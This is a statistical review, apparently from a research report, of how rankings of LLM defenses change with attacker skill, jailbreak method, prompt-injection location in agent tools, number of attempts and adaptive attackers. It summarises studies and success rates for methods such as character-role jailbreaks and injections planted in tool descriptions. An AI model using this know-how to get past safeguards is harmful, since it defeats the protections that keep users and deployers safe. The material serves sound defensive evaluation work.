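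The intercept $c$ differed between targets, ranging from −4.15 for Llama 2 7B to 2.98 for Qwen2.5 32B. An attacker with the same score as its target would therefore succeed about 2% of the time against Llama 2 7B and 95% of the time against Qwen2.5 32B. Llama 2 7B and three other early Llama models were much more resistant than their scores would suggest. Panfilov and colleagues attributed this to heavy safety training, which also made Llama 2 refuse harmless requests. Excluding these four models, a target's score explained 83% of the variation in the highest success rate against it.

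Different intercepts are compatible with a single ranking and mean only that resistance isn't the same as general ability. Different slopes, however, can make the ranking depend on the attacker's skill, and the fitted slopes ranged from 0.92 to 2.31. Putting the published slopes, intercepts and test scores into the formula gives these success rates for a weak and a strong attacker.

| Target | Slope | Attacker scoring 0.21 | Attacker scoring 0.62 |
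|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.18 | 2% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.40 | 28% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.05 | 27% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.39 | 41% | 90% |

The larger Qwen model is clearly more resistant than the smaller one to the weak attacker, but slightly less resistant to the strong attacker. The two models' lines cross at an attacker score of about 0.40. Llama 2 7B is by far the most resistant to both attackers.

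In the same calculation for all 22 open-weight targets, about 30 of the 231 pairs (13%) change order between the weakest and strongest attackers in the study (0.15 and 0.62), which gives a tau of 0.74. The same six Llama models are the most resistant against both attackers, and among them only the two smaller Llama 2 models swap places. Nearly all the reversals are among the middling and weak targets.

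The true share that comes from skill is probably lower than 13%, because errors in the fitted slopes make some lines cross when the true lines don't. The slopes of the two Qwen models in the table differ by 0.66, with a standard error of roughly 0.34. That would be borderline evidence even for a pair chosen in advance, and this one was picked from 231 pairs. The researchers also had to replace success rates of 0% with 1% before taking logits, which probably flattens the lines of targets that most attackers never beat.

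A straight line for each target can't show every kind of reversal. On average, the lines explained 64% of the variation in the logits, from 41% for Llama 2 13B to 81% for Vicuna 7B and Qwen2.5 32B. Some of the remaining variation is chance, since a true rate of 50% measured on 50 requests has a standard error of 7 points. Some may be skill that MMLU-Pro doesn't measure, which would raise an attacker's results against every target without changing the targets' order. The rest would come from attackers that are unusually good against particular targets, which would produce reversals that the lines don't show. Fitting a skill parameter for each attacker, instead of using its test score, would separate general skill from strength against particular targets.

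The slope depends on the attack method and the requests as well as the defense. Stronger attack methods both shifted the curves and made them steeper, as did using ClearHarm, a set of requests on which every attacker succeeded more often. Slopes from different studies are therefore comparable only if the methods and requests match.

The number of tries an attacker gets affects which skills matter. Judging which prompt is best, for example, helps only when the attacker can't try them all. In one experiment, Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker fixed and changed the model that scored its prompts. Better scoring raised the success rate when only the top-rated prompt counted, but made almost no difference when all 25 did.

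Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, used stronger attackers. They gave four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, 70 harmful requests to pursue in conversations with nine targets, and report an overall success rate of 97.14%. That equals 68 of 70, which suggests that a request counted as a success if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target succeeded. If so, the figure shows that the four attackers together succeeded on almost every request against at least one target, but not which target was hardest.

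### Does the gap explain human attacks?

Panfilov and colleagues predict that people will become less effective attackers once models surpass them in general ability. If success depends on the gap in ability between attacker and model, people should already find more capable models harder to beat. In two large public contests run by the security company Gray Swan, more capable models showed only a weak tendency to be harder to beat.

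In the more recent study, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against AI agents. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between these rates and the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, was −0.31. With only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so a fairly strong negative relationship remains possible. But attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Kimi K2 (8.5% versus 4.8%), although both models scored around 85% on the science test.

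*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier contest, in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. It also found limited correlation between robustness and capability. Both contests tested agents, and the recent one involved only prompt injection, so the gap may still matter more for jailbreaks. At best, the gap only partly explains which defenses are hard for people to beat.

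### How much people differ

In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) had 26 experienced red-teamers write 726 prompts, half of them with images, and sent every prompt to the same four models. This design suits the question because each attacker uses the same prompts against every defense. Seventeen other people then rated how harmful the responses were.

They analyzed the ratings with a mixed model, which estimates how widely members of a group vary around the average. On the logit scale, the standard deviation was 0.66 between participants and 1.92 between prompts. Moving up by one standard deviation therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 1.9 for a participant and 6.8 for a prompt. If these estimates are taken at face value, success depends much more on the prompt than on who wrote it.

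The 0.66 may describe raters rather than attackers. The appendix attributes it to participants, but the main text says that the statistical model had a term for annotators, the people who rated the responses. If the 0.66 describes raters, any difference in skill between attackers is included in the 1.92, because each prompt had one author. In either case, the term raises or lowers the results for all four models equally, so it can't show a reversal. Detecting a reversal would require a separate term for each participant's results against each model.

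The four models also differed so much in their resistance to attack that a reversal between the most and least resistant would be surprising. After adjustment, the chance of a successful attack was about 3% against Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 72% against Pixtral 12B, a difference of 4.5 logits.

An attacker's results also depend on the task they are given. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote instructions from five real red-teaming exercises into 45 versions that varied in which harms they named and in how much detail. The only attacker was a language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which followed each version against five targets, for a planned total of 22,500 attacks. The model succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't.

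On the logit scale, the standard deviation was 0.27 between target models, 0.21 between the types of harm named and 0.14 between the original sets of instructions. These estimates are rough because each comes from only three to five groups. The last also excludes the effect of including examples or definitions. Still, the choice of harm shifted the results almost as much as the choice of target did, partly because the five targets were similar. In a set of targets as varied as Van Doren and Ford's, the same shifts would be small compared with the differences between targets.

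The wording of the instructions affected some targets more than others. For harms to people's autonomy, replacing the broadest instructions with the most specific cut the attack success rate from 23.8% to 9.7% on an early version of Mistral 7B, but only from 26.6% to 21.4% on Mistral Small. The 7B model was harder to attack in both cases, and the gap grew from about 3 percentage points to about 12. When Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger attacker, success rates rose overall and the main effects of the instructions remained.

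People also learn from each other, so skill is hard to treat as a fixed number. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied Tensor Trust, a 2023 online game in which players guard a virtual bank account with instructions to a language model and try to break into other accounts. Of 415,644 attacks by 3,244 players, 7.9% succeeded. Every player could read the full text of each attack on their own account.

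Many players reused attacks they had received. Within a week, they reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.7% of those that had failed. In the strictest comparison, which covered 80,802 received attacks and adjusted for the text, the defense and the sender, the difference was still 7.3 percentage points. Texts that a player had received before first using them succeeded 16.4% of the time, while texts that nobody had used before succeeded 4.1% of the time. Part of that difference is due to selection, because players mostly copied attacks that had already worked.

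A single skill value for each player would miss these changes. A mediocre player becomes a better attacker after receiving a strong attack, and so does everyone else who receives it, so their results are not independent. Defenses also changed during play. After a player revised a beaten defense, the success rate of related attacks against it fell by 24.5 points relative to the same attacks on other accounts.

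We learn little about attackers' skill from a target that nearly everyone beats, or about a defense from a result that was nearly certain. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyzes a ten-day contest in which about 98% of the 217 active players solved the introductory challenge and about 34% solved the last one. The last challenge therefore separated players by skill far better than the first.

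### When experts choose the hard targets

In most contests, attackers choose their own targets, which can reverse a ranking even when strong and weak attackers find the same defense harder. Take defenses A and B from the first example, where B is more resistant to both attackers. Suppose the strong attacker makes 90% of the attempts on B, because it is a challenge, but only 10% of the attempts on A. The overall success rate is then 80% against B and 34% against A, so a leaderboard would put A far ahead.

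Tensor Trust matched players this way. Players typically chose from about ten accounts with balances similar to their own. Breaking into accounts raised a player's balance and being robbed lowered it, so players with high balances tended to be good at attacking, defending or both, and they mostly faced each other. Success rates in the game will therefore understate both the skill of expert attackers and the resistance of well-defended accounts.

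When a model enters a contest can also affect how hard it appears to attack. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 agent contest late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate against it. By then, participants had had time to practice on other models and could reuse the attacks that worked.

Dziemian and colleagues took precautions against bias from attackers choosing which models to attack. The contest site showed each participant different made-up names for the models and offered an effectively random model by default. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and success rates had no clear relation to the number of attackers. This rules out the simplest selection problem, in which attackers concentrate on a famous model.

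Hiding the models' names doesn't rule out every way that attacker skill could affect measured difficulty. Participants could see how a model responded and switch whenever they liked, so an expert bored with an easy target could move to a harder one without knowing its name. Two models attacked by the same number of people may also have faced attackers of different skill. This matters because the success rate counts attempts, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. The researchers found five groups of near-identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and for four of the five, a single person had written every attack.

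One way to check is to send the same attacks to every model. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest, leaving out the computer-use scenarios for models that can't process images. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the most resistant, with an attack success rate of 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the least resistant by a wide margin, but its 45% rate in the rerun was lower than those of Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%).

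The rerun also has a selection problem. Its attacks came mostly from successes against the weaker models, because attacks succeeded more often against those models. Gemini's improvement could mean that it had faced better attackers during the contest, or that attacks written for other weak models work less well against it.

### How much overlap a comparison needs

The model with a skill term can correct for which attackers faced which defenses, but only if the data connect the defenses through shared attackers. Suppose experts attack only defenses A and B, while beginners attack only C and D. Adding 1 to every expert's skill and 1 to the resistance of A and B leaves every predicted success rate unchanged. The data can therefore rank A against B and C against D, but collecting more data of the same kind would not make it possible to rank A against C.

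One attacker who tries both A and C is enough to connect the groups, but not to compare them precisely. If that person makes 50 attempts on each and succeeds about half the time, the estimated difference in resistance has a standard error of 0.4 logits. The 95% interval for the odds ratio then extends by a factor of about 2.2 in each direction from the estimate. Ten such people would reduce the standard error to 0.13.

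Even this assumes that all defenses have the same slope. To estimate slopes, each defense has to be tested against attackers with a wide range of skill, and the ranges have to overlap. If only experts have attacked A and only people of middling skill have attacked C, comparing their curves means extending at least one of them to skill levels at which that defense wasn't tested. A test with a single attacker covers no range of skill. *ACEA* (2026), for example, tests one automated attacker against four defenses for thirty rounds on each of four targets. Such results can rank the four defenses for that attacker, but they can't separate its skill from the general level of resistance or show whether the ranking would change with a better attacker.

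The cleanest solution is to assign attackers to defenses at random and have each attacker work on several, in random order so that practice doesn't favor whichever comes first. Where people must be free to choose, organizers can at least record who made each attempt and when. (Attackers who keep adjusting to one defense raise further problems, which a later section covers.)

Repeated contests are another source of overlap. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan ran its prompt injection contest again in the first quarter of 2026 and then in April, June, July and August. If some participants return and some models stay unchanged, their results can link one round to the next. The unchanged models are the safer link because returning participants may have improved between rounds.

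## When a different attack reverses the order of defenses

Assigning attackers to defenses at random controls for who attacks which defense, but an attack can still suit one defense better than another. Running the same attacks against all the defenses and comparing the rankings from each attack is the most direct way to see whether this changes the order.

### Interactions that a change of scale removes

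Suppose one attack succeeds 50% of the time against defense A and 20% against defense B, while a second attack succeeds 10% and 2.7% of the time. Going from A to B divides the odds of success by four for both attacks, from 1 to 1/4 and from 1/9 to 1/36. The gap is therefore 1.39 logits in both cases, and there is no interaction between attack and defense on that scale. The raw success rates appear to show one because B's advantage is 30 percentage points against the first attack and only 7.3 against the second.

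Statisticians call an interaction removable if a change of scale eliminates it. A reversal in the order of defenses remains under any change of scale, so a buyer who only wants to know which defense is safer needs to look for reversals.

A test for interaction checks whether the gaps between defenses vary from attack to attack. With enough data, the result can be highly significant even when every attack ranks the defenses identically, so a significant result is not evidence of a reversal.

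Which of two models looks safer can depend on the scale when comparing averages, but not when comparing single cells. For example, suppose attacks succeed against one model 1% of the time on one set of tasks and 70% on another, and against a second model 20% and 45% of the time. The second model looks safer if you average the percentages (32.5% against 35.5%), but the first looks safer if you average the logits. It's therefore worth checking whether a reversal between averages also appears in the individual sets of tasks.

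### The same text in two places

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested for reversals by changing only the location of a prompt injection. An AI agent calls tools, such as a function that looks up bank transactions. It reads a description of each tool before choosing one, and reads the tool's output afterwards. An attacker who controls a tool can plant instructions in either place. The researchers put identical text in one place or the other and kept the tasks, the other tools and the automatic success rule the same.

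They ran 6,830 attempts on 13 models in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with four task suites (banking, Slack, travel and office work). These are the average success rates for five of the models, in percent.

| Model | Text in tool output | Text in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 29.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8 | 74.6 |
| Ministral 3B | 16.6 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9 | 6.8 |
| Mistral Large | 61.6 | 53.6 |

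Gemini 3 Flash is one of the safest models against attacks in tool outputs, but the least safe of all 13 against attacks in tool descriptions. GPT-4.1 goes from one of the least safe to the third safest.

Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%, 95% interval 39.7% to 52.6%) changed order between tool outputs and tool descriptions, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.10. The models' ranking on tool outputs is therefore almost useless for predicting their ranking on tool descriptions. The interval accounts for uncertainty about the tasks but not about the choice of models.

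The choice of models matters because Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 behave very differently from the rest. Gemini 3 Flash alone accounts for 11 of the 35 reversals. Without these two models, 19 of the remaining 55 pairs reverse (35%), and tau rises to 0.31. Some reversals are between models with nearly equal rates, but in 18 of the 35, the two models' published rates differ by more than 10 points in both sets of results, in opposite directions.

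Five of the models have results on 403 matched task pairs, but the other eight have only 175, so some comparisons between models rest on different sets of tasks. This probably doesn't explain the reversals, because 16 of the 38 comparisons between models with the same number of task pairs also reverse (42%), which is close to the overall share. The reversals also appear without averaging over the suites. Within single suites, the share of model pairs that change order ranges from 38.5% (travel) to 57.7% (office work), although some of the results being compared come from only 25 attempts, so chance has a larger effect.

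Sakib and colleagues also tested the interaction by fitting a logistic regression with separate effects for the model, the place, the suite and the attacker's goal, then letting the effect of place differ between models. This added 12 parameters and improved the fit by a likelihood-ratio statistic of 1036.4. If moving the text shifted every model by the same number of logits, the statistic would average about 12. The published p-value of about 10⁻²¹⁴ is too extreme because the calculation treats the attempts as independent, when in fact the same tasks recur for every model. But it's hard to see how repeated tasks could produce a statistic 86 times its expected size.

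The position of the attack text alone explained almost none of the variation in success, because moving it raised success against some models and lowered it against others. The combination of model and position explained much more, and the combination of model and attacker's goal explained even more. Changing the attacker's goal while keeping the text in the same position might therefore also change how the models rank.

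### Can a tester predict the weaker place?

If each model is consistently more vulnerable in one of the two places, a tester could learn which one from earlier results. To check this, Sakib and colleagues used results from three suites to predict the more vulnerable place for each model in the fourth. The predictions were right in 76.9% of 52 cases, with an interval of 59.6% to 92.3%.

Always guessing "tool output" is a better baseline than a coin flip, because tool outputs were the weaker place more often than not. By the published rates, that guess would have been right in about 65% of cases. Most of the models were easy to predict, and for seven of them the prediction being tested was right on all four suites. For Qwen3 32B it was wrong on all four, because that model was weaker on tool descriptions in banking and office work and on tool outputs in Slack and travel.

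Attacks placed by this method succeeded 44.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for tool outputs alone and 46.5% for a tester who already knew the better place. The interval for the improvement runs from −1.5 to 18.2 points, which includes zero. Trying both places on five tasks worked about as well, raising the rate to 44.1% on the remaining tasks. Choosing a place based on how other companies' models behaved did worse than always using tool outputs, so a tester has to try each model.

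The study tests one main attack text in only two places, tool descriptions and tool outputs. A side experiment varied the wording on models that were vulnerable through tool descriptions, and the success rate ranged from 21.7% to 58.3%. The study didn't test those wordings in tool outputs, so it is unknown whether a different text would have reversed different pairs.

A small repeat outside AgentDojo again found large gaps between attacks through descriptions and attacks through outputs, but not every model was weaker to the same route as before. It used four models and four simple scenarios, with 20 runs per model through each route. Gemini 3 Flash again failed far more often on descriptions (100% against 0%), and GPT-4.1 again failed more often on outputs (100% against 50%). But Llama 3.3 70B, which had been much weaker on outputs in the main experiment, failed 75% of the time on descriptions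 and 25% on outputs.

### Thirteen jailbreaks, ten models

Prompt injection through tools is a special case, but ordinary jailbreaks can also reverse the order of defenses. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 published jailbreaks against ten models released between 2023 and 2025 and reported every success rate. For example, GPTFuzzer, which mutates ready-made prompt templates, succeeded 1% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 64% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and hides it inside another task, succeeded 79.5% of the time against Claude and 27% against Gemini. The two models' averages over all 13 attacks are almost the same, at 23.2% and 23.6%.

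Two measures summarize a whole table. One is Kendall's W, and the other is the share of defense pairs that two attacks put in opposite orders, averaged over every pair of attacks. The values below don't appear in the papers and were calculated for this report from the printed success rates.

| Table | Attacks | Defenses | Kendall's W | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, models | 13 | 10 | 0.53 | 31% |
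| Xu and colleagues, safeguards on Mistral 7B | 13 | 5 | 0.57 | 26% |
| Xu and colleagues, safeguards on Llama 3 8B | 13 | 5 | 0.48 | 25% |
| *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, models | 19 | 6 | 0.74 | 16% |

Unrelated rankings would reverse about half of the pairs and give a W of only 0.05 to 0.08 with this many attacks. All four tables show much more agreement than that, but still fall well short of a consistent order.

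Many of the reversals are small. In Xu and colleagues' table of models, the two models differ by more than 10 points under both attacks in about 31% of the reversals, or roughly 10% of all comparisons. (The rates are in steps of half a point, which suggests 200 requests per cell, so 10 points would be at least two standard errors.) But 30 of the 45 pairs of models have at least one of these large reversals among the 13 attacks, so the choice of attack can determine which model in those pairs looks safer.

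Some of the cells may reflect the test setup more than the model's resistance. The LLM-Adaptive attack succeeded at least 91% of the time against six models and at most 5% of the time against the other four. Five of the six have public weights and the other four are all closed, so the split could partly come from how much of the model the attacker can see. ReNeLLM scored exactly 0% against Qwen2.5-Max but 82% against a smaller Qwen model and 81% against a newer one, so the Qwen2.5-Max test is worth rerunning. Removing LLM-Adaptive from the calculation barely changes W.

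*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* cites two comparisons, each of nine defenses, that found no overall winner. They are PandaGuard, by Guobin Shen and colleagues (2025), and the Security-Efficiency-Utility study, by Xunguang Wang and colleagues (2026). The second also considered speed and usefulness, so a slow defense could miss first place even if it stopped every attack better than its rivals. Without the individual success rates, these results add little to the tables above.

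### What each defense reacts to

The order of defenses can reverse because different defenses respond to different things. An input filter reacts to how a request looks, and an output filter reacts to the answer, whatever prompt produced it. Training changes how the model responds, mostly to requests like those it was trained on. An attack that hides its purpose in the prompt may therefore get past an input filter but still produce an answer that an output filter recognizes, while an attack that disguises the answer may get past the output filter but trigger the input filter.

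Xu and colleagues tested five safeguards. SelfReminder adds a safety instruction to the system prompt. Llama Guard is a separate language model that screens requests. Hidden State Guard screens requests using the activations they produce inside a model. CircuitBreaker trains the model further, and Aligner is a second model that rewrites answers. The table shows the percentage by which each safeguard reduced the success rates of four attacks on Mistral 7B.

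| Attack | SelfReminder | Llama Guard | Hidden State Guard | CircuitBreaker | Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn conversation | 15 | 21 | 32 | 63 | 65 |
| Translated request | 78 | 87 | 20 | 86 | 34 |
| Persuasion | 1 | 33 | 100 | 68 | 2 |
| Request disguised as code | 61 | 96 | 100 | 80 | 58 |

Hidden State Guard stops every persuasion and code attack but ranks last against translation, probably because its classifier learned to recognize harmful requests from mostly English examples, though the researchers didn't test this. Both request filters do poorly against multi-turn conversations, in which each message can look harmless by itself. Aligner, which works with the model's answer, does best against these conversations but does almost nothing against persuasion, perhaps because persuasive prompts lead to answers that sound reasonable.

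The order of safeguards also depends on the model they protect. When ranks are summed over all 13 attacks, SelfReminder comes last on Mistral 7B and second on Llama 3 8B. Xu and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's weaker safety training, since a reminder only helps a model that has learned to follow it. Aligner cut the success of multi-turn attacks by 65% on Mistral and by under 2% on Llama. So a company that picks a safeguard from tests on another model may find that the order is different on its own model.

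### Training against known attacks

Reversals can also occur when training makes a model unusually resistant to one form of attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* includes three well-known prompts that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. They succeeded at least 95% of the time against the older Vicuna 7B, but at most 1% of the time against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, less often than plain requests (7% and 5%, respectively). The paper suggests that developers trained newer models to recognize these characters, so that using one reveals the attack.

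The same data contain a reversal that fits this explanation. Plain requests succeeded 46% of the time against GPT-3.5 and 16% against Llama 3.1 8B. With one of the three character prompts, called AIM, the rates were 2% and 33%. Both tests allowed five tries on each of 100 requests, so neither gap is likely to be due to chance. GPT-3.5 seems to have learned to recognize the AIM prompt in particular.

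How an attack was developed can matter as much as how the defense was. An attack called Adaptive succeeded on 2% of requests against Llama 2 and 100% against Llama 3.1, whereas an attack called DSN succeeded on 97% and 30%, respectively. But DSN uses five fixed strings of text, three of which the researchers had generated by optimizing against Llama 2. Its 97% success rate shows that Llama 2 is weak against an attack built for it, but Llama 2 may not be weak against an attack that wasn't tuned to any of the models.

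A model's intended use may also affect how well it resists a given attack. Fang and colleagues found that attacks written in a formal format, such as code or a specification, succeeded 65.2% of the time on average against GPT-5.1 and only 2.1% against GPT-OSS-120B. They suggest that a commercial assistant has to handle structured requests well, and that attackers can exploit this. The explanation is plausible but untested, and two models from the same company are little evidence for it.

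A safeguard for agents can fail simply because it checks the wrong place. Sakib and colleagues tested three safeguards on banking tasks with three models. One repeats the user's request, one puts markers around tool outputs (spotlighting), and one removes tools after inspecting their descriptions. Usefulness is the share of ordinary tasks completed, and all figures are in percent.

| Safeguard | Attack in tool output | Attack in tool description | Usefulness |
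|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 51.1 | 64.6 |
| Repeat the request | 10.4 | 54.6 | 72.9 |
| Spotlighting | 17.4 | 53.9 | 68.8 |
| Tool filter | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.1 |

Excluding the tool filter, the other three rows rank in reverse order for tool descriptions compared with tool outputs. The gaps in the description column are at most 3.5 points, so chance could easily have produced that order. It is safer to conclude that repeating the request helps with outputs but not with descriptions. The tool filter ranks first in both columns, but it does so by withholding tools the agent needs, so the agent completes less than half as many ordinary tasks.

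### Models that lose to nearly everything

Some comparisons between models rarely reverse. In Fang and colleagues' tests, all 30 attacks succeeded at least 50% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, while 25 of them succeeded less than 20% of the time against GPT-OSS-120B, so GPT-OSS-120B was more resistant to at least those 25. In Xu and colleagues' table, o1-mini was more resistant than GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B, DeepSeek-V3 and two of the Qwen models under all 13 attacks. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most resistant model, alone or tied, against 17 of the 19 attacks.

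A single safeguard can also lead against most attacks. Hidden State Guard was best or tied for best against 11 of 13 attacks on both models that Xu and colleagues protected with it, though it was weak against translation and multi-turn conversations.

The largest claim of this kind comes from *AlcaTRAz*, which compares its own defense with three others on 33 models and 22 types of attack. The defense inserts punctuation at chosen points in a prompt to disrupt jailbreaks. It came first in 73.4% of the 726 combinations of model and attack. RA-LLM, which randomly drops parts of the prompt, came first in 23.5%, and Llama Guard in 0.1%.

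That ranking uses a composite score, which adds the reduction in harmful compliance to the change in how well the model answers ordinary questions, both on scales from 0 to 10. The second part is the same for every attack. Llama Guard lost an average of 7.52 points on it because it blocked so many ordinary questions in this test, while AlcaTRAz lost 0.27. On harmful compliance alone, Llama Guard did much better, averaging 1.30 against AlcaTRAz's 4.48. The composite score is a reasonable way to choose a defense, since a useful defense must also let the model answer ordinary questions, but it makes the order look steadier across attacks than resistance alone would.

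AlcaTRAz and RA-LLM affected ordinary questions almost equally, so the comparison between them is mostly about resistance to attacks. AlcaTRAz did better on most models for 18 of the 22 attack types, and RA-LLM did better for the other four. AlcaTRAz won in about three quarters of all combinations of model and attack type, but two combinations picked at random would still favor different defenses roughly 37% of the time. AlcaTRAz also had an advantage because it was developed using the same 22 attack types and the same judge, though with different prompts.

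### How much depends on the pairing

The general strength of a defense can be compared with the effect of particular pairings by splitting the variation in a table into three parts, which are differences between the models' averages, differences between the attacks' averages, and the effect of pairing a particular model with a particular attack. Calculated here from the printed rates, the shares in Xu and colleagues' table are 37% for the model, 26% for the attack and 37% for the pairing. With 200 requests per cell, sampling error would account for only about 2% of the pairing's share. In the *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* table, the shares are 52%, 23% and 25%, in the same order. In Sakib and colleagues' averages, they are 43% for the model, 2% for the place of the text and 54% for the pairing.

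These shares are calculated in percentage points, so part of each pairing effect may disappear on a different scale. The shares also depend on how widely the models differ, as correlations between tests do. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* compares models ranging from Vicuna 7B, which most attacks beat more than 90% of the time, to Claude Sonnet 4, which most attacks beat less than 5% of the time, so differences between models were bound to explain much of the variation in attack success.

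Among Xu and colleagues' ten models, switching attacks reversed the order of two models more often when their average success rates were close. Five models had averages between 56% and 63% (the weaker group), and three had averages between 16% and 24% (the stronger group). Switching from one attack to another reversed the order of a weaker and a stronger model only 10% of the time, but it reversed the order of two weaker models 52% of the time and of two stronger models 44% of the time. The differences in success rate behind reversals within a group were often large. For example, an attack using ciphers succeeded 68% of the time against Mistral 7B and 9.5% against GPT-3.5 Turbo, while translated requests succeeded 48% of the time against Mistral 7B and 68.5% against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

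A difference of 30 points or more in average success rate is therefore fairly good evidence that one model will hold up better against another attack of the same general kind, but weaker evidence when the kind of attack changes. GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite were about 31 points apart in Cisco's single-prompt tests, yet their order reversed under multi-turn attack. Cisco sells security products for AI systems and gains if buyers distrust published scores, but Sakib and colleagues found a similar reversal, with GPT-4.1 about 46 points worse than Gemini 3 Flash in one place and 68 points better in the other.

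## How persistence and adaptation change the order of defenses

An attacker who fails can try again, and a capable one will change the attack after seeing how the defense responded. Either retrying or adapting can reverse which of two defenses is harder to break, even when the forbidden requests and the general kind of attack stay the same.

### More attempts can reverse the order

Suppose defense A fails on 5% of attempts for every prompt, while defense B fails on 30% of attempts for 30% of the prompts and never fails on the others. With K attempts per prompt, the best-of-K formula gives an attack success rate of $1-0.95^K$ against A and $0.3\,(1-0.7^K)$ against B.

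| Attempts per prompt | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9% |
| 3 | 14% | 20% |
| 6 | 26% | 26% |
| 10 | 40% | 29% |
| 100 | 99% | 30% |

Defense A looks better than defense B when the attacker gets one attempt, the two are equal at six attempts, and B is much better at 100. Attacks on B's weak prompts succeed within the first few attempts, and further attempts don't help the attacker. Under A, an attacker who keeps trying can eventually succeed on any prompt.

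The share of prompts on which all K attempts fail is the average of $(1-p)^K$ over all prompts, where $p$ is the probability that one attempt on a prompt succeeds. With 100 attempts, an attacker will almost always succeed at least once on a prompt with a $p$ of 5%, but has a 99% chance of failing every time on one with a $p$ of 0.01%. The ranking of defenses against a persistent attacker therefore depends on how many prompts have a $p$ close to zero.

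Real defenses have many such prompts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analyzed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 HarmBench prompts. For any single prompt, the chance of surviving falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over prompts, however, success against most of the models followed a power law:

$$-\ln(\text{ASR}_K) \approx a\,K^{-b}.$$

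Once the ASR is close to 100%, the left side nearly equals the share of prompts still unbroken. With a $b$ of 0.5, the attacker has to quadruple the number of attempts to halve that share.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows this law for large $K$ exactly when the density of $p$ near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$. When $b$ is smaller, more prompts have a tiny $p$ and the attacker progresses more slowly. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Attackers broke every prompt within their budget, so there was no long tail of hard-to-break prompts, and the success rate rose faster than any power law.

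If two defenses follow power laws with different exponents, the one with the smaller $b$ eventually has the lower attack success rate, whatever the values of $a$. For example, if the first defense has $a=3$ and $b=0.5$ and the second has $a=2$ and $b=0.25$, the attack success rates on the first attempt are 5% and 14%, so the first defense looks better. After 100 attempts, the rates are 74% and 53%.

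Testers cannot observe a tiny $p$ directly. If 70 prompts each withstand 100 attempts, the 7,000 straight failures are still compatible with a $p$ of 0.04% on every prompt. At that rate, 10,000 attempts per prompt would break about 98% of the prompts. As a partial remedy, Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the success rates of the individual prompts and use it to calculate the curve for larger budgets. On simulated data, this method estimated $b$ with about a tenth of the error of the usual curve fitting. It still relies on the distribution keeping its shape in a region where no attempt has yet succeeded.

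### When the attacker learns between attempts

All of this assumes that attackers don't improve with repeated attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the attacker can learn. In each of its 21 scenarios, a language model does a small job, such as drafting support replies or reviewing code, and the attacker controls part of the text that the model reads. Fixed rules check the output for a violation.

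Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, for a total of 945 battles. An attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and feedback from the checker. The defender had no memory of earlier rounds. The table shows the attack success rate against each defender if scoring stops after a given round.

| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
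|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Gemini, Opus and GPT-5.4 are almost indistinguishable after the first round, but with more rounds Gemini is clearly the least resistant. Opus and GPT-5.4 change places between rounds 10 and 15, though the final gap is only 25 successes against 30, out of 315 battles each. Under a broader rule that searches the whole output for protected information, Opus does worse than GPT-5.4 after 15 rounds (15.2% against 10.8%). Neither gap is large enough to rule out chance, so these results are not evidence that the order of Opus and GPT-5.4 really changes with the number of rounds.

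Learning from earlier attempts helped attackers much more than repetition alone. On three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave all attackers 15 attempts but let only some see their earlier ones. Those that could see them won 13 of 36 battles, and the others won none.

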